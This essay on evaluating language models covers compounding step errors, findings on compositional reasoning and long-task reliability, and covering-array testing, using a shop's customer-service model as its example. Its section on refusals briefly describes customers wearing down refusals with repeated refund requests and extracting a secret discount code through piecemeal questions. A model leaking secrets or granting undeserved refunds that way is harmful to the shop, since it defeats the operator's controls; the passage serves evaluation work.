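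The operator can sometimes make the tester's assumptions true by using a program to build the complex behaviour from simple ones. For example, an ordinary program could split a sum into columns, send the model each column as a separate prompt in a fixed format, and put the answers together itself. The program would guarantee the procedure and the order of the steps. The model would receive only 200 different prompts, none of which mentions the position of the column, so with greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic the tester could check them all. The shop could handle returns in a similar way, with a program that applies the deadlines and asks the model only whether the customer's reason describes a fault. The tester would still need to test that question on messages that customers might write.

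## Whether success on the parts predicts success on the whole

Suppose a task has n steps, a model fails each step with probability e, and a single failed step ruins the task. If the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 37 per cent, so a model that looks almost perfect on single steps would fail the whole task more often than not. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show how long a task can be before the success rate drops to s:

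n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e).

For a 50 per cent success rate, this gives a task length of 69 steps if the model fails 1 per cent of steps, and 693 if it fails 0.1 per cent.

The formula is a useful baseline, but real failures may not be independent. Suppose the model never fails a step on half of all tasks and fails 0.2 per cent of steps on the other half. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the model now completes about 57 per cent of 1,000-step tasks because its failures are concentrated in fewer of them. Failures can also become more common as a task goes on, in which case testing steps in isolation overestimates success on the whole task. A model may also correct its own mistakes, and if it corrects nine out of ten, the success rate rises from 37 to about 90 per cent.

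The model may also reach its answer without the steps the tester has in mind. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, studied HotpotQA, a set of questions meant to require facts from several paragraphs. A model built to reason in a single step did about as well as the best multi-step models of the time. People who had not seen all the necessary paragraphs answered over 80 per cent of the questions.

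### Sums longer than the training examples

Barman and colleagues fine-tuned six models, each on 50,000 addition problems with numbers up to a certain length, and then tested them on slightly longer numbers.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
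| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

A sum of 34-digit numbers has only a few more columns than one of 30-digit numbers. If Lucie-7B added column by column and made independent errors, it should have got more than 95 per cent of the longest sums right.

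Barman and colleagues then gave the models extra help with numbers. For Qwen3-0.6B, they added position labels showing which digits belong in the same column. Its accuracy rose from zero to 72.9 per cent on the slightly longer sums and to 34.2 per cent on the longest. The labels contain no rule for carrying, so once the model could line up the digits, it learned more about addition from the same kind of examples.

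Another kind of help, extra training on numerical features, improved Llama-3.2-1B's internal representations but hardly changed its performance on the longest sums. After ordinary fine-tuning, a simple classifier could read the last digit of each number being added from the model's activations, with 87 and 98 per cent accuracy, but it could read the last digit of the sum only 12.7 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. The extra training raised that figure to 84.8 per cent, but the model still got only 0.1 per cent of the longest sums right.

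These are small models trained for one task, so the results don't show that a frontier model would fail in the same way.

### Forming a rule and applying it

For their other main experiments, Barman and colleagues used ten existing models without training them further: Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-0.5B, OLMo-2-32B, SmolLM2-360M and SmolLM2-135M. The last part of each name gives the number of parameters in billions (B) or millions (M). They turned off the Qwen3 models' "thinking", the long reasoning that such models can write before they answer. So these results don't cover frontier models either, or current models at their best.

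One experiment used 214 pairs of school mathematics problems based on the GSM8K collection. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so the general formula is (a − b − c) × d. The partner problem has the same structure but concerns a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The experiment tested whether the model could solve the second problem directly, whether it could write the general formula for the first, and whether it could use its own formula to solve the second.

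Qwen3-32B got 91.6 per cent right when solving the second problem directly, and Qwen3-8B got 90.2 per cent. When they had to use their own formulas, Qwen3-32B got 86.9 per cent right and Qwen3-8B only 72.0 per cent, and a test of final answers would not have shown most of that difference.

The researchers then made the numbers in the second problem much larger, up to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 of the 214 problems in both versions. It got 181 of those 191 right with the original numbers, but only 90 with the large ones. Llama-3.1-70B still wrote the right formula more than 85 per cent of the time, but its accuracy in applying its formulas fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent. OLMo-2-32B wrote about 78 per cent of the formulas correctly but got no answers right with the large numbers.

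Much of this drop probably comes from doing long arithmetic without a calculator, which an operator could provide. Writing a formula first didn't help much in itself. With the large numbers, Qwen3-32B scored 43.5 per cent using its formula and 45.3 per cent when given the same list of values without a formula. Barman and colleagues warn that they chose the problems by hand and that some may have been in the models' training data.

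### Chaining the steps together

The closest test of the compositional hypothesis used 50 rules, each made of one to five simple operations such as adding, doubling or squaring. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.6 per cent of the separate calculations right. The rules had three operations on average, so the baseline predicts about 99 per cent accuracy on the whole problems.

When the model had to give only the final answer, it scored 27.5 per cent. When it also had to give the result of each numbered step, it scored 97.2 per cent, close to the prediction from the tests of the parts. The model, the calculations and the steps listed in the instructions were the same both times. Success on the parts was therefore a good guide to success on the whole only when the model wrote the parts out.

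Even spelling out the steps doesn't always help. Qwen3-8B got 83.9 per cent right when given numbered steps, but 98.7 per cent when given the rule as a paragraph and left to work out the steps itself.

In another experiment, the prompt contained a complete rule for column addition, and the model had to write down the digits, the carry and the total so far after every column. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of five-digit sums right and 39 per cent of 35-digit sums. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many columns, so the baseline predicts 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. With only 100 sums at each length, the gap between 39 and 48 per cent could be chance. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 per cent to zero, whereas the baseline predicts 25 per cent.

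Qwen3-32B's results fit the baseline fairly well, but its written steps were mostly wrong. It removed the right digits from the two numbers more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but wrote the correct carry in only 49.4 per cent of steps, about what it would have scored by always writing the same value, and the correct digit of the answer in only 14.2 per cent. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote only zeros for the total in its steps and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all lengths it got 594 sums right, but the answer matched the result of its written steps in only 28 of them, so it must have found most of those totals some other way. A tester who graded the steps would have expected it to fail almost every time, though the totals alone might have suggested that it was following the rule.

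A geometry experiment showed the same gap on yes-or-no questions. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4 per cent of them correctly, but reached the answer by a sound derivation in only 17.6 per cent. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call performance defeasible evidence of competence at best, meaning that further evidence can overturn it.

### Combining two facts

Language models can fail to combine facts that they can recall separately. In 2022 Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and general knowledge that required two facts, and called this shortfall the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples in which the model can get from x to f(x), and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but not directly from x to g(f(x)). For example, a model might correctly answer who wrote a book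 and when that person was born, but give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the book's author. The paper found the gap in newer models too, including some from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested this under controlled conditions, with questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For a held-out group of people, the models without special training got up to 97 per cent of single facts right. Even when a model could correctly give both the friend's name and the friend's birthday in answer to separate questions, it mostly failed to combine them. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), studies of models' internals show that a model often retrieves the linking fact, here the friend's name, but its later layers don't use it.

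Models that reason at length or look things up can still fail to connect the facts. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that some chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the right number of steps but were only partly correct. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) gave models a search tool for scientific questions, and they sometimes answered wrongly even after the search had found the right evidence. This failure was more typical of Mistral's models, while GPT-5 was more likely to miss the evidence.

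### Many steps in a row

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep doing an easy task. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B without thinking, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. It must therefore have failed at least 4.5 per cent of turns on average, far more than its first turn would suggest.

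To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even when all the earlier answers were right, and it fell further as the share of wrong ones grew. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy after a long, correct history, but mistakes in the history still made them less accurate. Such mistakes did not affect the Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

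Earlier mistakes can't cause a model's first one, so they don't change the baseline for tasks that a single error ruins. They matter in a long customer chat, where a wrong price in the third message need not make the rest useless. Measuring the failure rate in the middle of long runs is also risky, because the figure would include steps that follow a mistake, and the baseline would then predict too little success.

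Models that think before answering can handle much longer tasks in one turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of additions each model could do with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly, managed no more than six. If GPT-5 did the additions one by one with independent errors, it got about one in 10,000 wrong. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 isolated additions, all answered correctly, to show an error rate that low. But numbers can be added in any order, so GPT-5 may not have added them one at a time.

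One task in Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) required the model to follow a hidden chain, using a tool that revealed only the next link with each call. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded on chains of two and four links, and succeeded 87 per cent of the time on chains of eight. With 16 links, its success rate was only 13 per cent, compared with the 76 per cent predicted by the baseline. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 100 per cent with four links to 20 per cent with eight.

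Mittal nevertheless concludes that success usually follows the baseline's pattern, because that pattern fitted the results better than two other simple curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. This conclusion warrants caution because the models are mostly from 2024 and some of the figures are inconsistent. With the reported average of 0.61 per step, the baseline gives a success rate of about 2 per cent on an eight-step task, but Mittal projects 42 per cent. Mittal also cites a 2023 study by Dziri and colleagues, in which accuracy fell sharply as problems became more complex.

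### Agents on longer tasks

METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured this way. This is the baseline again, with minutes instead of steps. If it holds, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was a quarter to a sixth, so the agents were less reliable on short tasks than this assumption predicts from their results on longer ones.

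Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, accepts a newer analysis with the formula

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task and λ sets the overall scale. If k = 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord warns that another formula fits the data slightly better and gives a very different answer for high reliability. The two differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed 99 per cent of the time.

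Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such data can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that agents still complete may just be the easy ones. As with benchmark questions, running each task more than once helps to show whether an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks has a 50% chance on each one or always completes the same half.

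Zhao applied this idea to METR's data. For five frontier models in the first release, the repeated runs were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate, but only under assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The failure rate might rise during a task, or human time might be a poor measure of difficulty. Zhao thinks finding out would require experiments on the same task at several lengths.

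A tester can also divide one long task into stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 for the four-stage task "Implement paper". They prepared the situation at the start of each stage and ran the agent ten times from there. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed every time at every stage, which put the upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt below 1 in 2,700. Ten failures on the whole task would have given a much higher limit.

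Estimating an agent's success on a whole task from its success on each stage can mislead, because the agent might have reached the later stages by another route and been in a better position to continue. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that estimates from stages vary less than estimates from whole attempts but are biased, and can be too low. When the ability is dangerous, an underestimate is more worrying than an overestimate. Agents may also have become better at recovering from mistakes, since METR's researchers noticed that newer models adapted more often instead of repeating a failed action.

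### Several demands at once

A prompt can also set several requirements at once. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o followed each of six coding instructions when given one at a time. The model always included a licence notice when asked, but kept to the line-length limit only 86.8 per cent of the time and to the rule on variable-name length 79.4 per cent. If its failures on the six instructions were independent, it would follow all six together about 68 per cent of the time. The failures may well be related, since longer variable names make longer lines.

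In Skill-Mix, a test from 2023, a model has to write a short text that shows several randomly chosen language skills at once. A list of 100 skills would give about 75 million possible sets of five, so a tester can try only a small sample.

### Refusals, tone and values

Nearly all of this evidence is about skill, and much less of it is about whether a model's refusals, tone or stated values in short exchanges predict its behaviour in long ones. Sinha and colleagues cite work in which larger models' personalities changed more over a conversation. They think this may have the same cause as the effect of past mistakes, because in both cases the model continues the pattern of the text so far. If they are right, the shop can learn little about its model's tone in the fortieth message of an argument by checking it on 1,000 polite opening messages.

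The baseline applies to refusals too. Suppose the model refuses 99.9 per cent of requests for refunds that the shop doesn't owe. If a customer tries 1,000 times and the replies are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that the model will agree to a refund at least once. Within one conversation the replies are not independent, because the model's earlier refusals are part of its input. Those refusals might make it more likely to keep refusing, or the customer's repeated requests might make it less likely to. The tester can find out which happens only by running long conversations.

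Sometimes a request can be split into parts that each give a model no reason to refuse. A customer could ask how long the staff discount code is, then whether it contains a year, then what it begins with. A model that refuses to reveal the whole code might answer each of these questions, and a test that only asks for the code directly wouldn't show this.

### Where tests of the parts are worth doing

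The parts predicted the whole best when the task was short, the steps were fixed in advance and the model wrote each one out. Llama-3.1-8B's 97.2 per cent is the clearest case, but Qwen3-8B scored lower on the same task, so success isn't guaranteed even under these conditions. When models answered without showing their working, combined two facts or made long chains of tool calls, their scores on the parts often predicted much better results than they achieved on the whole. Newer models can do longer tasks, but a tester still has to check whether their results on the parts carry over to the whole.

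Testing the parts may not save any work. Suppose the shop wants to be 95 per cent confident that a 1,000-step task succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. The failure rate per step must then be below about 0.005 per cent, and showing this takes around 58,000 isolated steps without a failure. Running the whole task 59 times without a failure would take 59,000 steps, and the shop wouldn't have to assume that the steps are independent or that the model performs them the same way in isolation.

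Testing the steps separately requires fewer tests when the same steps occur in many different tasks. If ten steps can be combined into thousands of kinds of customer request, the shop can't run every kind 59 times, but it can test the ten steps thoroughly. It should still run a sample of whole requests, including some of the longest, and compare the results with those predicted from the step tests.

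## Testing combinations of prompt features

A message to the furniture shop's model has a topic, a language, a length and a sender, who may be a customer or a member of staff. If each of the model's failures depends on only a few features like these, a short list of prompts can cover a huge number of combinations. Software engineers call this method combinatorial testing. It deals with features that are present together in a prompt, whereas the compositional hypothesis is about the steps a model takes to answer the prompt.

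### Covering every pair

Three features with two values each make eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values.

| Test | Language | Sender | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Customer | Short |
| 2 | English | Staff | Long |
| 3 | Dutch | Customer | Long |
| 4 | Dutch | Staff | Short |

Test 3 will reveal the problem if the model fails on all long Dutch messages, but none of the four tests will detect a failure that occurs only when those messages come from staff.

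A t-way combination is a choice of values for t of the features. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines the t-way coverage of a set of tests as the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in at least one test. A combination is valid if it can occur, so a tool error in a chat that has no tools does not count. The four tests above have two-way coverage of 100 per cent and three-way coverage of 50 per cent.

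A covering array is a list of tests with complete t-way coverage, and t is its strength. The mathematician Charles Colbourn also defines a mixed-level version for features with different numbers of values, which is what most testers would need.

### Ten features with four values

Suppose the shop's tester chooses ten features: topic, language, sender's role, length, available tools, tone, type of product, time since delivery, stage of the conversation, and how much the prompt looks like part of a test. If each feature has four values, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations. Pairwise coverage requires including only 720 pairs of values, because there are 45 pairs of features and each has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values.

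Every test includes 45 of these pairs, one for each pair of features, so 16 tests would be enough if no pair appeared twice. Fewer than 16 can't be enough, because any two features have 16 pairs of values and each test covers only one of them. With four values per feature, 16 tests work for up to five features. According to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019), six features need 19 tests and seven need 21. A set of tests that works for ten features also works for any seven of them, so ten features need at least 21 tests.

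The tester can build an array for ten features with 28 tests. The tester numbers the values of each feature from 1 to 4, takes a 16-test array for the first five features, and gives the sixth feature the same value as the first in every test, the seventh the same value as the second, and so on. This covers every pair of values except those in which a feature and its copy have different values. For each of the 12 ordered pairs of different values, a and b, the tester then adds a test in which the first five features all have value a and the other five all have value b. The smallest possible array for ten features therefore has between 21 and 28 tests.

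NIST, the US standards institute, says that the smallest possible size of a covering array is generally unknown, except for pairwise coverage of two-valued features. Testers can download ready-made arrays from NIST, and in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, Grömping calls for making such arrays easier to obtain.

The 28 tests are a clear improvement on 28 random combinations, which would leave out about 118 of the 720 pairs on average.

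### A failure that needs four values

Suppose the model fails only on long, angry messages in Dutch about warranties. This failure requires a particular value for each of four features, which together have 4⁴ = 256 combinations of values. The 28 tests can include at most 28 of these. If the faulty combination is equally likely to be any of the 256, the array misses it at least 89 per cent of the time. For a 21-test array, the minimum is about 92 per cent.

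The fault would affect 4,096 of the 1,048,576 combinations. Twenty-eight random combinations would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, so the array has almost no advantage over random testing for a failure like this one. The tester would need 766 random combinations for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

A stronger array would certainly include it, but would need many more tests. Four-way coverage of the shop's features requires at least 256 tests. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array of 3,713 tests for ten features with six values each, where the theoretical minimum is 1,296. The shop could use that array by replacing the fifth and sixth values with any of the other four, though an array designed for four values could be smaller.

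*Improved Strength Four Covering Arrays with Three Symbols* (2015) cites a NIST study in which failures of ordinary software involved combinations of up to six parameters. Cody and colleagues also cite evidence that a limited number of interactions cause nearly all software failures. These findings come from programs that people wrote line by line, so a tester can't infer from them how many prompt features it takes to make a language model fail.

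### What a clean result assumes

If all 28 replies are good, the tester can conclude that the model handles all 1,048,576 combinations, but only with three assumptions.

- The ten features include everything that makes a difference to whether the model fails.
- The model treats all prompts with the same ten values alike.
- Every failure comes from at most two values, and the model fails whenever those values occur together.

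Given these assumptions, any failing combination would contain a faulty pair. At least one of the 28 tests includes that pair, so that test would have failed.

Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, give a general account of this kind of reasoning. They argue that a set of tests means little without the hypotheses that connect it to the rest of the program's behaviour, and write the connection as

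hypotheses + success on the tests ⇒ correctness.

Stronger hypotheses about a program allow fewer tests. The number ranges from every possible case, when the tester assumes almost nothing, to zero, when the tester assumes the program is correct. If an incorrect program passes the tests, it must violate one of the hypotheses.

One of their hypotheses, uniformity, corresponds to the assumption that the model treats prompts with the same features alike. In Gaudel's (2017) version, if a program is right for any one value in a subdomain (a part of the possible inputs), it is right for all of them. Bernot and colleagues call uniformity a strong hypothesis that may seem unreasonable at first, but say that testers often assume it without saying so.

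How reasonable it is to let one test stand for a group of inputs depends on how the tester divides up the inputs. Bernot and colleagues base the divisions on the program's specification. For a program that checks whether a list of numbers is in order, they distinguish four cases, according to whether the first two numbers are in order and whether the rest of the list is. The shop can use its returns policy in the same way. If customers have 14 days to return clearance items and 30 days for everything else, the shop can divide the time since delivery into 0–14 days, 15–30 days and more than 30 days. A test at 20 days then stands for all the days from 15 to 30, but it would miss a model that miscounts by one day, because that model would fail only at the edges of the range.

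Language models can easily violate uniformity, because two prompts with the same features can differ in wording. The small Llama model that Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned responded to the exact words of its system prompt rather than their meaning. Replies also vary at random, and Cody and colleagues warn that testing each combination once may not be enough for systems that vary this way. If a faulty pair causes a bad reply 20 per cent of the time, one reply will probably look fine, but 14 replies have about a 96 per cent chance of including a bad one. The tester could write 14 differently worded prompts for each of the 28 combinations, or 392 in all, which would also give some evidence of whether wording matters.

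The regularity hypothesis is that a program that handles every form of input up to a certain size also handles larger inputs. For a program that inserts a number into a sorted list, Bernot and colleagues suggest trying every form of list up to a chosen length. The shop's tester makes a similar assumption when testing conversations of up to ten messages and drawing conclusions about conversations of forty. The assumption about pairs is also similar, but it concerns the number of interacting features instead of length. If no combination of two values causes a failure, the tester assumes that no larger combination does.

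A specification can also fail to mention something the program's behaviour depends on. Bernot and colleagues describe a faulty program that stores numbers in a stack and reports the top one. It gives the wrong answer only if someone has added exactly one number since last removing one. A natural-looking set of checks never creates that situation, so it misses the fault. They note that a tester who could read the code would find it. But reading a language model's weights is much less informative.

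In Cody and colleagues' own experiment, the results depended heavily on the choice of features. They trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. At 45 degrees, it recognised 49 per cent of the digits whose pairs of feature values had all appeared in the training data, but only 18 per cent of those with a new pair. They used four features: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its position in a compressed representation that another neural network had learned. When they left out the position feature, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotating an image hardly changes whether it has a loop or how dark it is. These results are for images, but a tester who lists the wrong features of a prompt could have the same problem.

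### Choosing, measuring and varying the features

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, propose a way to find the relevant features. They regard both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, and distinguish them by what the behaviour depends on. A capability varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum. A propensity varies with incentives, such as how strongly a user justifies a harmful request. In both cases the tester wants to know

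p(v | π, θ),

the probability of behaviour v when the situation has features π and the system has properties θ. The tester keeps the system fixed and changes π. This requires no explanation of how the network works, in the same way that someone can find out how hard a blow a glass withstands without knowing its molecular structure.

Suppose the shop wants to measure its model's propensity to grant undeserved refunds. The tester first specifies the system, including any filters, then proposes a feature that might cause the behaviour, such as repeated requests, and defines a scale for it. Voudouris and colleagues insist on defining the scale before the test and without reference to the model's performance. The number of times the customer has asked would qualify, but a "persuasiveness" score based on which messages had worked would be circular.

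The tester then varies the number of requests, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and repeats each condition many times. If the model grants the refund 0, 1, 6 and 30 per cent of the time after one, two, four and eight requests, the shop learns that persistence is a problem and roughly when it begins. The average across all four conditions, about 9 per cent, would hide this pattern. The tester can also vary a second feature, such as whether the customer mentions that a manager will read the conversation, to see whether the two features interact.

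Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a mature theory of which features matter for AI systems. They suggest borrowing first guesses from psychology, economics and computer science, and revising them as results come in. Their example shows how easily a test can measure something other than what was intended. They present it as a measure of honesty under pressure, but they propose to record whether the system gives disallowed practical advice, which it could do honestly.

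They also hope such curves will let testers extrapolate to tasks that are too hard for people to check or too dangerous to try. For a dangerous task, a tester would measure performance on harmless tasks with the same structure and extend the curve. But an extended curve is reliable only if the trend continues beyond the tested range. Barman and colleagues' fine-tuned models added numbers of familiar lengths fairly well but failed almost completely when the numbers were a few digits longer.

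### Benchmark averages and latent variables

A benchmark score usually averages over tasks that are difficult for different reasons. Voudouris and colleagues describe a model that solves 62.5 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems. They compare reporting this score to dipping eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, into a cup of tea and announcing a temperature of 62.5 per cent because five of the eight reacted. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score depends on which indicators were available and doesn't show what would happen with hotter tea or different indicators.

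They object to red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, for a similar reason. It tests only a small set of situations that people happened to think of, and it can't show whether a model misbehaves only under contrived provocation or in many circumstances.

The objection to averages applies when a tester treats the score as a measure of ability. The shop can estimate how often the model quotes the wrong returns deadline to its customers by averaging over a random sample of their messages. It needs to know the relevant features only if it wants to explain the failures or predict what will happen when the messages change.

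Some testers use item response theory, a method from educational testing, to get more from the same answers. Its simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets

probability of a correct answer = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)).

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 50 per cent chance for one of difficulty 1. Ability and difficulty are latent variables, so nobody observes them directly. A computer chooses the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers.

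Voudouris and colleagues object that "difficulty" then only records which questions models tended to get wrong. Two questions can be equally difficult for unrelated reasons, and the number doesn't help anyone write a new question that is equally hard. The estimates can also change when testers add other models to the comparison, although a model's capability doesn't depend on what it is compared with. If the formula were exactly right, the difference in ability between two models should not depend on the others, so a large shift in that difference would suggest that the formula fits poorly. Voudouris and colleagues object only when the difficulty comes from the answers alone, and they accept psychologists' use of such formulas with theories that predict which tasks will be hard.

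Latent variables are still attractive because they can reduce the number of queries needed. PromptEval, an earlier method that Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses them to measure how much a model's score depends on the template, the standard wording around each question. It uses a version of the formula above in which a value for each template replaces each model's ability, so every answer provides information about both the template and the question. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, it estimated the spread of scores across 100 templates with about as many queries as two ordinary tests with one template each.

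This saving depends on another structural hypothesis, that a good template helps on every question and a hard question is hard with every template. If one template causes failures only on questions about dates, the method will spread that effect over all the questions. It can then estimate the overall scores well and still miss that this template fails on questions about dates.

### What tests of pairs and single changes missed

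In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how many failures a tester would miss by running only some of the combinations. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 1,500 questions. They changed each picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and the text of each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, which gave 20 versions of the picture, 20 of the text and 400 combinations per question. They ran every combination, so they could check what any smaller set of tests would have found.

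One model, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and with each of the 40 single changes, but failed on 155 of them (29 per cent) under at least one combination of changes. Qwen3-VL failed on 170 of 658 such questions (26 per cent). In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred and when the question contained a few misread characters, but answered "brown" with both changes.

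The average failure rate hardly showed this. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests failed for either model, because an affected question failed under only about seven of the 400 combinations on average. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90 per cent failed again. They also checked 71 of the failures by hand and judged 57 to be genuine.

Pairwise coverage of the four features (type and strength of the picture change, type and strength of the text change) takes at least 25 tests, because there are five types of picture change and five types of text change. Wan and Wang compared several ways to choose 25 tests for each question.

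| Choice of 25 tests | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Affected questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often made other models fail | 80% | 80% |

The arrays did better than random choice but missed more than 40 per cent of the affected questions. Even the best of the 64 arrays tested found fewer affected questions than the strongest-first rule did. Many failures depended on the exact types and strengths of both changes, and pairwise coverage does not guarantee finding such failures. Results from other models were the most useful guide, but collecting them for the first time took hundreds of thousands of queries, so this approach mainly suits developers who already have them.

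The study also gives a reason to doubt uniformity. Each strength of text change used a separate random choice of letters, so a stronger change was not simply a weaker one with more errors added. Some failures may therefore have come from which letters changed rather than from the type or strength of the change, and another sentence with the same feature values might have caused no problem.

Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, had more success with a different goal, predicting average accuracy. They measured models' accuracy under one or two changes at a time and trained a separate program to predict it under three or four. If the changes acted independently, a tester could predict accuracy under a combination by multiplying the accuracies under each change. Their program could also learn from the results for pairs how changes interact.

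Three changes, each either left out or applied at one of five strengths, give 216 combinations. Arif and colleagues ran the 91 that involved at most two changes and predicted the results of the other 125. They report an aggregate error of less than 7 per cent. The error reached 10.9 percentage points on one task when all three changes had a strength of at least 3. Four of the five tasks used image models. The fifth used RoBERTa, an older language model, to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. The changes in that task involved synonyms, spelling, contractions and punctuation.

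These results are compatible with Wan and Wang's, because accuracy over a whole set of inputs can fall smoothly as changes accumulate even if a few combinations make particular inputs fail unexpectedly. A shop that wants an average failure rate under several changes could try a prediction like Arif and colleagues', but the privacy officer could not rely on such a prediction to know that no message reveals an address. Arif and colleagues warn that their method can be wrong when three changes interact in a way that tests of pairs don't reveal. They found that adding a modest number of three-way tests improved the predictions.

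Neither study tested a text-only chat model, so the gap between pairs and full combinations could be larger or smaller for the shop's model. The shop can measure the gap on a small scale. Five of its features give 1,024 full combinations, and a pairwise array needs only 16. A tester could write 50 ordinary requests in all 1,024 versions, send the 51,200 prompts, and count how many of the failing requests the 16 tests would have caught.
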